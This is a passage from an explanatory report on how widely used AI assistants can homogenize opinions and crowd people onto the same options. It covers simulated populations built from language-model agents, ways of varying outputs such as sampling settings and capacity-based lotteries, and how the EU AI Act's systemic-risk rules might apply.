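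The donated files also contained ChatGPT's replies, which Zaman and Garimella didn't use but another study could compare across users. The main obstacle is the panel's size. If one user in 1,000 asks about clinics on a given morning, a panel this size will include about one of them, which is too few to measure correlation. People who donate their histories for money may also differ from other users.

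Donated data carry a privacy risk even without names. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users explicitly described themselves, then had a model guess traits such as country and gender from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, where 1 is perfect. It was less reliable for some groups, mistaking half of the women for men and correctly identifying nobody aged 45 or over.

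Public collections such as WildChat are easier to use because the users agreed to publication, but they come from people who chose a particular free site. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained unusually many requests for image-generation prompts, so it is a poor guide to how people use the main assistants.

A data clean room could give outsiders access to much larger samples. It runs approved calculations on data that researchers can't see or copy. OpenAI used one to link ChatGPT use to the occupations of about 130,000 users. An outside partner approved each query and allowed no results for groups of fewer than 100 people. A provider could let independent researchers query its logs in the same way, with noise added to the answers, though the provider could still refuse queries it objected to.

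## Can simulated populations predict the effects?

Usage logs and field trials can reveal a harm only after real people have received the advice. Researchers hope to find some harms before release by testing a new response policy on a simulated population, in which language models play the users. These simulations can help a developer decide which risks to test on real people. They can't yet reliably predict how large an effect will be, and they may be weakest at measuring homogenization.

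### How to build a simulated population

Each simulated person, or agent, is a language model instructed to act as a particular person. The simplest instructions list only demographics, such as age, gender and education. Better ones add the person's survey answers or an interview transcript. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas, so their supply is no longer a limit.

Agents also need a memory. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a widely copied design in which each agent records what happens to it, draws conclusions from the record and makes plans. Its agents lived in a virtual village called Smallville, and 100 human judges compared the agents' answers for believability, which is a lower standard than accuracy.

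A network determines which agents talk to each other, and ordinary software keeps track of the simulated world. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents in a city with roads, jobs and shops. On a typical day, an agent had about 492 interactions, of which 466 were lookups of information about the city and only 9 were messages to other agents.

To estimate the effect of a change, researchers run the same simulated population with and without it. Piao and colleagues ran their economy once with a basic income of $1,000 a month for every agent and once without. The simulated stock markets described earlier work similarly, with a price as the environment.

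### A test of new beach advice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would crowd beaches more than the current one does. It could proceed as follows.

1. Draw 2,000 families from a travel survey and create an agent for each, with a home, a car and memories of past trips. Link families who would plausibly share tips.
2. Write software that tracks the coast road and turns cars away from full car parks.
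3. Have each agent ask the real assistant for a beach in its own words, then decide where to go. Another company's model should play the families, so that the advice and the reactions don't come from the same source.
4. Run the same Saturday with no assistant, with the current model and with the new one.
5. Repeat this for many Saturdays and compare how many cars are turned away.
6. Check the runs with the current model against real car park counts, and write down the forecast before release.

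Suppose that over 25 simulated Saturdays, the new model turns away an average of 120 more cars than the current one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 200. The standard error is 200/√25, or 40, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but the standard error covers only chance variation within the simulation, not any error from agents behaving differently from people.

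That possibility can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, 60% of the families followed the advice, so 60 cars arrived at a beach with 40 parking spaces. If the simulated agents behave that way but only 30% of real families would, then only 30 real cars would arrive and everyone could park. The developer should therefore repeat the test with a range of assumptions about how many people follow the advice.

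Counting what the assistant tells 2,000 different askers is useful even if the agents react unrealistically to the answers, as long as their questions are realistic. It would also reveal more than sending one question repeatedly from a blank account.

### How closely agents match individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built the best-known simulation of specific people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games and took part in five published experiments, then repeated these measures two weeks later. In the original headline result, as reported in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), agents built from the interviews matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as participants matched their own when they retook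 the survey.

Park and colleagues have since revised the paper, and the current results come from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure | Agents with demographics only | Agents with interviews and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
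| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Always giving the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of survey answers, so demographics added almost nothing to accuracy. This rule would score about 75% on the measure that produced the 85% figure.

The exaggerated effects are a serious problem for predicting population-scale harms, because many of these harms involve small shifts. In one of the five experiments, real people showed practically no effect (0.04 standard deviations). Agents given only demographics showed an effect of 0.23, and agents given only survey answers showed an effect of 0.16 in the opposite direction. Agents given interviews avoided both errors, but a single experiment is weak evidence that they would do so reliably.

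Interviews and surveys also didn't help predict choices in the economic games, which involved real money. Guessing the average choice for each person was about as accurate. Crowding depends more on choices like these than on survey answers.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) also found that demographics help little. Two models answered 31 questions on behalf of more than 2,300 Americans. Llama-2-13B gave the real person's answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.1% and 39.8%. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. Personas changed accuracy most on a few questions and in small groups, where the estimates are also noisiest. Both models are far weaker than current ones.

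Newer results are better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained on surveys. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 given a few examples had an error of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for the specially trained model. These errors are small for a survey forecast but larger than the 2-point shift in the earlier election example. Some of the error should cancel when a developer compares two runs of the same simulated population.

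### How groups of agents behave

A simulated population can be inaccurate even if each agent is accurate individually, because agents can influence one another in ways that people don't. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and had each name a letter. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Groups of 24 and groups of 200 both soon settled on one letter without central coordination.

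Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference. In a test with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time. But after failing with M and then with Q, an agent chose M next 85% of the time, while after failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences pushed groups toward M, and testing only an agent's first choice could not have revealed them.

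Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival letter. To overturn the convention, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. The researchers don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and their results suggest that using agents this way could produce very different forecasts from different models.

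Agents can also be too easy to persuade. In AgentSociety's test on gun control, some agents heard only arguments against their own view. Of these, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% changed sides. By contrast, the most persuasive AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment would move real people by an estimated 15.9 points on a 100-point scale.

Piao and colleagues compared some results with real events. When Hurricane Dorian reached their simulated city, the share of agents traveling fell from 70–90% to about 30% and then recovered, roughly as real travel had in 2019. The basic income raised spending and reduced depression, as a program in Texas had. These are fairly easy tests, since most people would predict that a hurricane keeps travelers at home. The language model may also have read about both events in training, a risk that *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023)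 noted for simulations of real events.

### Ten million agents

Large simulations take a lot of compute because the model must generate a new answer for every agent in every round. Simulating 10 million agents over eight rounds would take 80 million requests. *APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 209,900.

Their method groups similar agents and queries only some of them, called prototypes. The others get a blend of the answers from the prototypes most like them. Very unusual agents answer for themselves, because blending would erase them. Finally, the method audits a sample of the agents that received blended answers. If everyone has the same chance of an audit, the corrected result is

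average blended answer + average of (own answer − blended answer) among audited agents

Suppose the blended answers average 60% support for a policy. If the audited agents' blended answers also average 60%, but only 55% of those agents support the policy when queried, the method's estimate is 55%.

In a simulated response to a chemical attack on a subway, the final answers from Zheng and colleagues' method had a divergence of 0.094 from those of a full simulation, where 0 means identical distributions. Two competing methods scored 0.191 and 0.264. At least 9% of the agents would still have to change their answers for the distributions to match. A developer looking for a 2-point shift would need a much closer match. Zheng and colleagues did get closer matches in smaller populations.

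The audit also compares the shortcut only with the full simulation, not with real people. The shortcut can therefore preserve the model's biases at scale, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They started with about 90,000 real survey respondents and added slightly altered versions of them to reach 10 million agents, so the larger population contains no more information about real people than the survey did.

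### The control group is also AI

In a simulated test for homogenization, a language model plays both the people who use an assistant and the people who don't. If a developer asks simulated writers who have no assistant for a metaphor about time, a model still writes their answers, and most of them may choose a river. Suppose real people would produce an effective number of 10 metaphors working alone and 5 with an assistant. If the simulated writers produce 5 either way, the simulation will show no loss of variety, even though the assistant would halve it among real people.

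A similar error occurs when the simulated people share the assistant's opinions. In an earlier example, average support for a tax was 50, and an assistant moved everyone 5% of the way to 60, which raised the average by 0.5 points. If the simulated people start at 58, the assistant raises their average by only 0.1 points. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* argues more generally that models' biases may make simulated debates less realistic.

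Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, documented the lack of variation early. They had ChatGPT adopt the personas of Americans and rate 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a national survey, but individual ratings varied less, and the relationships between ratings and people's characteristics often differed significantly from those in the survey.

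Simulations with too little variation can undercount the people most at risk. In the earlier debt example, 2.3% of families were more than two standard deviations above the average. If the simulated families had only 0.70 of the real spread, like the survey answers of Park and colleagues' demographic agents, 0.2% would be above the same level. With 0.87 of the real spread, 1.1% would be.

Agents may also grow more alike during a long simulation, according to *Simulating Public Administration Crisis*. A run without the assistant would show this drift, but the agents would still have less variety for the assistant to reduce.

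However, simulations don't always understate variety. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, studied 40 people who shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had agents given those people's personas repeat the tasks. The agents closely matched people's decisions about whether to buy (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but only about 2% of the agents chose the same product as the person they simulated. The agents often explored more varied products than the people did. Park and colleagues found that the older model GPT-4o showed little of the compression that Claude Opus 5.5 did. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction, and an unchecked simulation is poor evidence about how much variety an assistant removes.

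### Calibration, mixtures and rankings

One reply is to calibrate the agents on real people. When Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' interviews and answers, it matched 75.2% of survey answers and removed a median of 69% of the measured distortions. But in the economic games, the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer. This kind of training also requires real answers to the questions of interest, which don't exist for reactions to a policy the developer hasn't released.

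A developer could instead correct the averages with a human sample, using Zheng and colleagues' formula with real people in place of audited agents. This may be only slightly more precise than surveying those people and ignoring the agents. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and agents match 73% of individuals. With 500 real people, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the survey alone. Giving the agents less weight would reduce the corrected estimate's standard error to about 2.0.

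Adding agents doesn't solve this. Madden (2025) warns in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that large simulated samples can look far more precise than they are. Madden recommends limiting their size according to how well they agree with human data, and checking accuracy separately for each subgroup.

Mixing models might cancel some of their individual quirks. For example, the letters that won in Ashery and colleagues' groups varied between models. But that study used one model per group and left mixtures for future work. Mixing can't remove preferences that most models share, such as comparing time to a river. In Kohli's study, the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes, which suggests that the benefit of mixing could be limited.

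The most convincing reply is to use simulations to rank possibilities, not to forecast effects. Park and colleagues' best prompted agents exaggerated the experimental effects about fivefold, but the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92. With only five experiments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. Still, a developer with 20 proposed changes could use a simulation to pick three for trials in real towns. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) similarly suggests using simulations to pilot large policy changes.

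### The record on forecasts

None of these studies reports a population-wide effect that a simulation predicted before researchers observed it. The closest evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues, which Madden describes. In that study, GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized their results. But predicting how individuals respond to a treatment is easier than predicting crowding or feedback, which also depend on how people affect one another.

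AI providers could produce the missing evidence. A provider that releases a model to some regions before others could publish its simulated forecast before the release and then compare it with what happened.

### Conditions for policy use

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a convincing conversation shows an agent can play a role, but not that it makes decisions as a person would. Outcomes can also depend more on the environment than on the agents. In the beach test, for example, the order in which families leave home determines who gets a space, and a live traffic report could prevent the queue. A developer that treated these parts of the environment as technical details could mistake their effects for effects of the assistant.

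Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions for policymakers.

- They should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, because the historical data used to check them may reflect discrimination.
- The people in the simulated population should help to design it, check it and interpret the results.
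- Identifiable people should be accountable for each decision, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

Independent validation also matters when AI providers simulate the effects of their own models, since they have an interest in a reassuring result. Validation is difficult even for an honest investigator, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy that wasn't chosen.

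Luo and colleagues also warn that accurate simulations could be misused. A crowd model that helps planners improve an evacuation could also help an attacker cause the most disruption. Similarly, someone who wanted to tilt an election could learn how from a simulation good enough to show that an assistant would do so unintentionally.

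## Does deliberately varying the outputs help?

Deliberately varying a model's answers (output diversification) can spread people across more options without giving anyone bad advice. It works best when ordinary software picks at random among answers that are already good. Telling a model to be original is less reliable, and some methods change the wording more than the ideas.

### Sampling settings

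The simplest method is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's less likely words more likely. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model names the oak 92% of the time and each of eight other trees 1% of the time at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the oak's share to 55%.

A higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely in a longer reply. If the chance of a badly chosen word rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of 200-word replies with at least one such word rises from 18% to 87%. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites evidence that higher temperatures add more incoherence than novelty. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that replies to open-ended requests stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures. *Sampling More, Getting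 Less* (2026) warns that measures of variety are misleading when many of the replies are poor, because nonsensical replies differ widely from one another.

### Asking for several answers

A person can instead ask a model for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write, for example, five jokes about coffee and state a probability for each. A typical set of jokes contains different ones, even though the most typical single joke is always much the same. The prompt can also require each answer's probability to be below a threshold, and lower thresholds produced more variety.

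In creative writing, this made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. Human raters also scored pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One reply at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all the gain. The basic method lowered writing quality, as graded by another model, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Versions that had the model reason first or write over several turns improved quality in larger models. On factual questions with many right answers, nearly all the answers remained correct.

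Asking a model to list its answers may matter more than asking it to state their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 89.8% of the valid ones, and also asking for probabilities reduced this to 84.3%. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

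To vary what users get, the provider still has to choose one joke from each list of five. If the assistant always showed the most likely one, every user could get the same joke. If software instead picked one at random for each user, the effective number of jokes would be 5 even if every list were identical.

### Asking for originality

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request is enough. They wrote five variations on "Write a metaphor about" a topic and tried them with 12 topics on 15 models. In one variation, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to consider what most language models would write and then do something different.

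All five raised the embedding measures of variety. With the poet prompt, the effective number of dimensions along which the replies differed rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The ideas changed less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that a labeling model could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labeling model also failed to classify about twice as many replies as before, which makes both figures less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues did not determine whether the metaphors got better or worse.

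In Collier's experiment, models told to avoid the obvious answer mostly agreed on the next one, presumably because they had all ruled out the same answer. Neely reports that personal details or a supplied random number did shift the answers.

The random number should come from outside the model. In *Picking a Random Number*, Mihalik asked models for a random number between 1 and 6, and every model chose 4 most often. Each major AI company in this small test had at least one model that chose only 4.

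### Models with a reason to differ

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give different answers when that is the whole task. They gave 301 Americans and 16 models 12 prompts, such as "Name a city." Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded only if their answer matched that of another player of the same kind, and some only if it differed. The players couldn't communicate. The table shows how often two answers matched.

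| Players | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive but stayed more alike than people. Two players choosing at random would agree 27% of the time if they had fewer than four options, and 4% of the time if they had 25. The agreement rate varied greatly between models. When they should have differed, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time.

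The models' written reasoning usually included a sensible plan to name something obscure, but similar models often choose the same obscure things. Telling a model that it was playing against an exact copy of itself reduced agreement by only about 2 percentage points. The highest temperatures reduced it more, but people still did better.

In theory, a player who chooses uniformly at random from n options will match the other player only 1 time in n, whatever the other does, and no strategy can guarantee a lower rate. Ballestero and colleagues therefore had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Agreement fell to 12% between copies of the same model and 3% between different models. The models had plenty of answers to choose from but didn't pick evenly. Software could make that pick uniformly at random instead. The main experiment used models available in November 2025,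 so newer ones may do better.

### Training for variety

Developers can also reward variety during training, so that users don't have to ask for it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods. DivPO selects training examples to keep good but rare replies, while CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *PRISM* (2026) lists newer methods that reward rare outcomes or differences in meaning.

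An earlier example showed how a slight preference among raters could lead a model to use a familiar metaphor 88% of the time. Suppose the developer adds a rarity bonus of 0.1 × (−ln p), where p is the share of replies that use a given metaphor. With the other numbers unchanged, the familiar metaphor's share falls to 73%.

The same bonus encourages bad answers, because they are also rare. If one of two answers earns 0.5 less reward than the other, the bonus raises its share of outputs from 0.7% to 7.6%. Methods that check quality before rewarding rarity should avoid much of this if the check is good. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) warns that a different solution can be risky or costly even when it passes an automatic check. Models can also vary their outputs too much, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) covers both this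 problem and too little variety.

### Personalization

Personalization is the easiest kind of variation to defend, because the answers differ for a reason. It adds variety only when the relevant facts about people differ. In Baldinger's study, investors discussed their own finances with an assistant, and using it still raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta (2026), in *Your Portfolio on AI*, notes that the advice moved people toward index funds through personalization. This helped them, reducing their expected loss of return from poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios.

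Personalization may help less than hoped where variety matters more. Ballestero and colleagues gave models personas based on real participants, including details such as age and occupation. This brought the models' answers closer to people's but did not help two models give different answers from each other. Personalization can also cause crowding. For example, an assistant that sends each patient to the nearest clinic will overwhelm the one in the center of town.

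### Dividing people by capacity

When several options are about equally good, the assistant can choose one at random for each person, but the odds should not always be equal. Suppose the two clinics from the earlier example have 7,000 and 3,000 places instead of 6,000 each, and 10,000 people ask which to visit. An even split sends 5,000 people to each, so the small clinic turns away 2,000 people while the large one has 2,000 empty places.

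If the assistant instead sends people in proportion to capacity, 70% to the large clinic and 30% to the small one, neither fills up before the other.

| Policy | Patients at which a clinic is full | Turned away out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 6,000 | about 2,000 |
| Everyone to the large clinic | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| In proportion to capacity | 10,000 | about 37 |

The last 37 are due to chance, because independent draws rarely produce exactly 7,000 and 3,000. An assistant that kept count could avoid this by sending exactly seven of every ten people to the large clinic.

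The right split depends on how many places are still free at each clinic. If another company's assistant has already sent 4,000 people to the large clinic, each clinic has 3,000 places left, and an even split is right for the remaining 6,000 patients. An assistant that doesn't know about those 4,000 people will send too many to the large clinic.

### Lotteries for scarce places

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that when there isn't enough of a good for everyone, fairness often requires a lottery. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why someone is owed a good as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51% and 49%. Giving it to the first patient automatically leaves the second with no chance of getting it,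 though their claims are almost equal. Broome proposed a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds, here 51 to 49.

Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, so a fixed ranking turns small errors into guaranteed rejections. If several institutions use similar rankings, the same people can be rejected every time.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can be very unfair if someone with a weak claim beats someone with a much stronger one. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives half of the places to the people with the strongest claims and fills the rest by lottery from people near the cutoff.

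A test of the partial lottery used Swiss unemployment records, with places in a support program for a quarter of the applicants. The program aims to help people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When a model chose the top quarter, about 63% of those chosen fitted that description. The partial lottery lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points.

Another version reduced accuracy less. It used 11 models trained on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. A lottery then assigned the remaining places, with better odds for people whom more of the models had ranked in the top quarter. For one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the lottery and reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%.

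In simulations with more than two institutions, a partial lottery that gave up 2% of the expected benefit reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by over 20%. The lottery shares out rejections more evenly but, as Hedden and Raghavan's argument about hiring implies, it doesn't create more places.

### Objections to varying answers

Randomizing outputs treats like cases differently. Two patients with the same illness might ask a minute apart and hear about different clinics. If the clinics are equally good, neither patient has much to complain about, and it would make little sense to send both to the same queue just to treat them identically. When two patients need the same kidney, only one can have it, and giving them equal odds is the closest thing to equal treatment.

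The practical problems are more serious. People can keep asking until they get the answer they want, and a company accused of discrimination can blame chance. A provider can limit both problems by making one random draw per person and recording the result, so that repeated questions get the same answer and an auditor can check the draw. In some settings, any lottery would be wrong. Jain and colleagues give the example of criminal justice, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts.

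Some people will also get worse advice. Suppose the large clinic cures 80% of its patients and the small one 78%. Sending 3,000 people to the small clinic leads to 60 fewer cures than if the large one could treat everybody. But sending everyone to the large clinic would leave those 3,000 untreated, which means 2,400 fewer cures than if it had room for them.

Traffic is a harder case because the drivers an app keeps on the slow road could have arrived sooner. In the earlier example, the best plan puts 1,000 drivers on the side road, which then takes 30 minutes, while the highway takes 40. If 2,000 drivers use the app and it picks half of them at random each day to take the side road, each driver averages 35 minutes. If all of them take the side road, every trip takes 40 minutes. Everyone gains over time, but on any one day a driver told to stay on the highway would save time by ignoring the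 app. The app should tell drivers that it is sharing out the faster road, since those who find out on their own may stop trusting it.

The variety may also be only in the wording. Rios-Sialer points out that replies can use a broad vocabulary and still mean essentially the same thing. If an assistant recommends the same clinic in many different phrasings, the clinic will fill just as fast. A provider should therefore count the different options that people receive, since an embedding-based diversity score could rise while the recommendations stay the same.

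### When to vary an answer

An answer should vary when a well-informed reviewer would accept each option for the person receiving it and somebody benefits if other people get a different one.

| Request | Vary the answer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A drug dose or a boiling point | No | Different answers would mean errors |
| What to do about a gas leak | No | Everyone needs the safest advice |
| A summary of a ballot measure | Not its slant | Opposite slants would cancel out on average, but every reader would still get a biased summary |
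| A party for a voter who matches two equally well | Yes, or name both | Always naming the larger party takes votes from the smaller one |
| A book that will change your life | Yes | Tastes differ, and many books would do |
| One of several good clinics | Yes, by free capacity | Places are limited |

The first condition leaves room for judgment. It is reasonable to suggest a slightly worse restaurant if the best one has a two-hour queue, but not to suggest a slightly worse cancer treatment to add variety.

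### More providers or different actions

Using several providers also adds variety, but less than good randomization can. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model gave the same answer 58% of the time without any incentive, and different models did so 36% of the time. If ten providers with those agreement rates had equal shares of users, two random users would get the same answer

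0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 36% ≈ 38%

of the time. A single provider whose model listed answers and then picked one at random would get this down to 12%.

Having more providers helps with problems that randomization can't fix. A random draw covers only the options that one model can produce and ranks highly, and another model may produce others. Having more providers also limits the damage when only one provider's models are wrong, as in Kohli's simulated market.

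Independent information is even more useful. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of the applicants are highly productive, and two firms each hire a quarter of the applicants. If both firms' AI systems read résumés, 69% of the people they hire are highly productive. If one system reads résumés and the other reads equally informative cover letters, the figure is 73% at both firms. Adding random noise to identical résumé scores would also make the firms' choices differ, but it would add no information about the applicants.

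Sometimes it is better to leave the advice alone and vary what happens next. In Kohli's simulation, varying clients' automatic selling rules worked far better than adding noise to the agents' views. This approach also works when the advice should never vary. For example, an AI can recommend a flu vaccine to everyone over 65 but suggest different weeks to different people so that pharmacies can keep up.

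## What does the EU AI Act require of providers?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Homogenization and correlated outputs are not listed in the legal definition, but it could cover both, because a risk can qualify even if no single output is faulty. The main obstacle to covering them is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

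### The legal definition

The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act, has three elements.

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that equal or surpass what the most advanced general-purpose models can do.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
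- It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a provider has to consider harms that haven't happened yet.

The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own, suggest a broad reading of "systemic risk". *Recital 110* lists possible systemic risks, including effects on democratic processes and economic security, and the danger that one event sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. It describes systemic risks as growing with both a model's capabilities and its reach.

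### Which models, and which duties

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission should consider the number of business and end users, among other things.

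Training compute is a poor guide to population-scale harm. The Act's systemic-risk rules automatically cover a model trained with enough compute, even if few people use it, but they cover a small model that half of Europe uses for advice only if the Commission designates it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
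- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using it
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, or demonstrate it in some other adequate way.

### The Code of Practice

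The Commission published such a code in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which explains how to carry out the duties in Article 55. Signing is voluntary. Georgetown University's CSET reported that month that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had expressed support. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

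The chapter's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
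- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by listing candidates, analyzing the nature and sources of each, and deciding which ones qualify. The Code's examples of candidates include risks to economic security, democratic processes, public mental health and freedom of expression.

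Under Appendix 1, the three elements of the legal definition are essential, and six other features also count toward the decision. The appendix then lists possible sources of risk, including a model's abilities (such as persuasion), its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias), and its circumstances (such as its number of users and its interactions with other AI systems). A tendency to give everyone the same answer isn't on the list, but the list is open-ended.

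After release, signatories must monitor the model's effects, including in their own products. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, working with outside researchers and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy, but leaves the choice to signatories. They must also normally give independent evaluators free access to the model. An evaluator could use that access to ask the model the same question many times, but couldn't see what it had told real users.

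### Two test cases

Suppose a provider's model advises millions of European investors, through the provider's chatbot and banks' apps, and tends to tell them all to sell at the same time. Suppose also that its answers about politics gradually lead people to think about public questions in the same few ways. The table applies the Code's six additional features to both cases.

| Feature | Correlated financial advice | Homogenization of opinion |
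|---|---|---|
| Grows with capabilities | Some evidence | Little evidence |
| Grows with reach | Yes | Yes |
| Develops quickly | Yes | No |
| Sets off other risks or chain reactions | Yes, since falling prices trigger more selling | Possibly |
| Hard to reverse | Partly, since prices can recover | Possibly |
| A few actors or events can trigger it | Yes, such as one faulty update | Yes, such as one training decision |

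The financial case fits most of the legal definition. A crash would threaten economic security, and the advice would spread along the value chain through the banks' apps.

The link to high-impact capabilities is harder to establish. Simple portfolio insurance formulas produced waves of selling in 1987, so the risk isn't strictly specific to advanced AI. A provider could also point to Kohli's simulation, where automatic selling rules caused most of the damage. Those rules could run on any computer, and if they were part of a bank's software, the provider could argue that the risk didn't come from its model. Ross and colleagues, however, found that more capable models traded more alike, which suggests that the risk grows with capability. But the Code lists that as an additional feature, while being specific to high-impact capabilities is an essential one.

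Severity depends on how much money users trade on the advice, which nobody knows. It may also depend on other providers. As with the two assistants that together overfilled one clinic, each company could correctly find that its own users' trades were harmless on their own, even if the combined selling caused a crash. The Code tells companies to consider interactions with other AI systems, but doesn't require them to pool their data.

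Homogenization of opinion could affect democratic processes, but it probably isn't harmful manipulation as the Code describes it, because nobody is strategically distorting beliefs. It could qualify if a developer deliberately biased the answers. Otherwise, the provider would have to identify the risk through the open-ended process.

The link to capabilities is also weaker here. In a 2023 study, GPT-3's suggestions were enough to shift people's opinions, and newer models mostly cover a wider range of claims. A less advanced assistant that came installed on every phone might reach as many people as a more capable one, though a regulator could reasonably reply that people rely on these assistants because they are so capable, which makes their reach a result of their capabilities.

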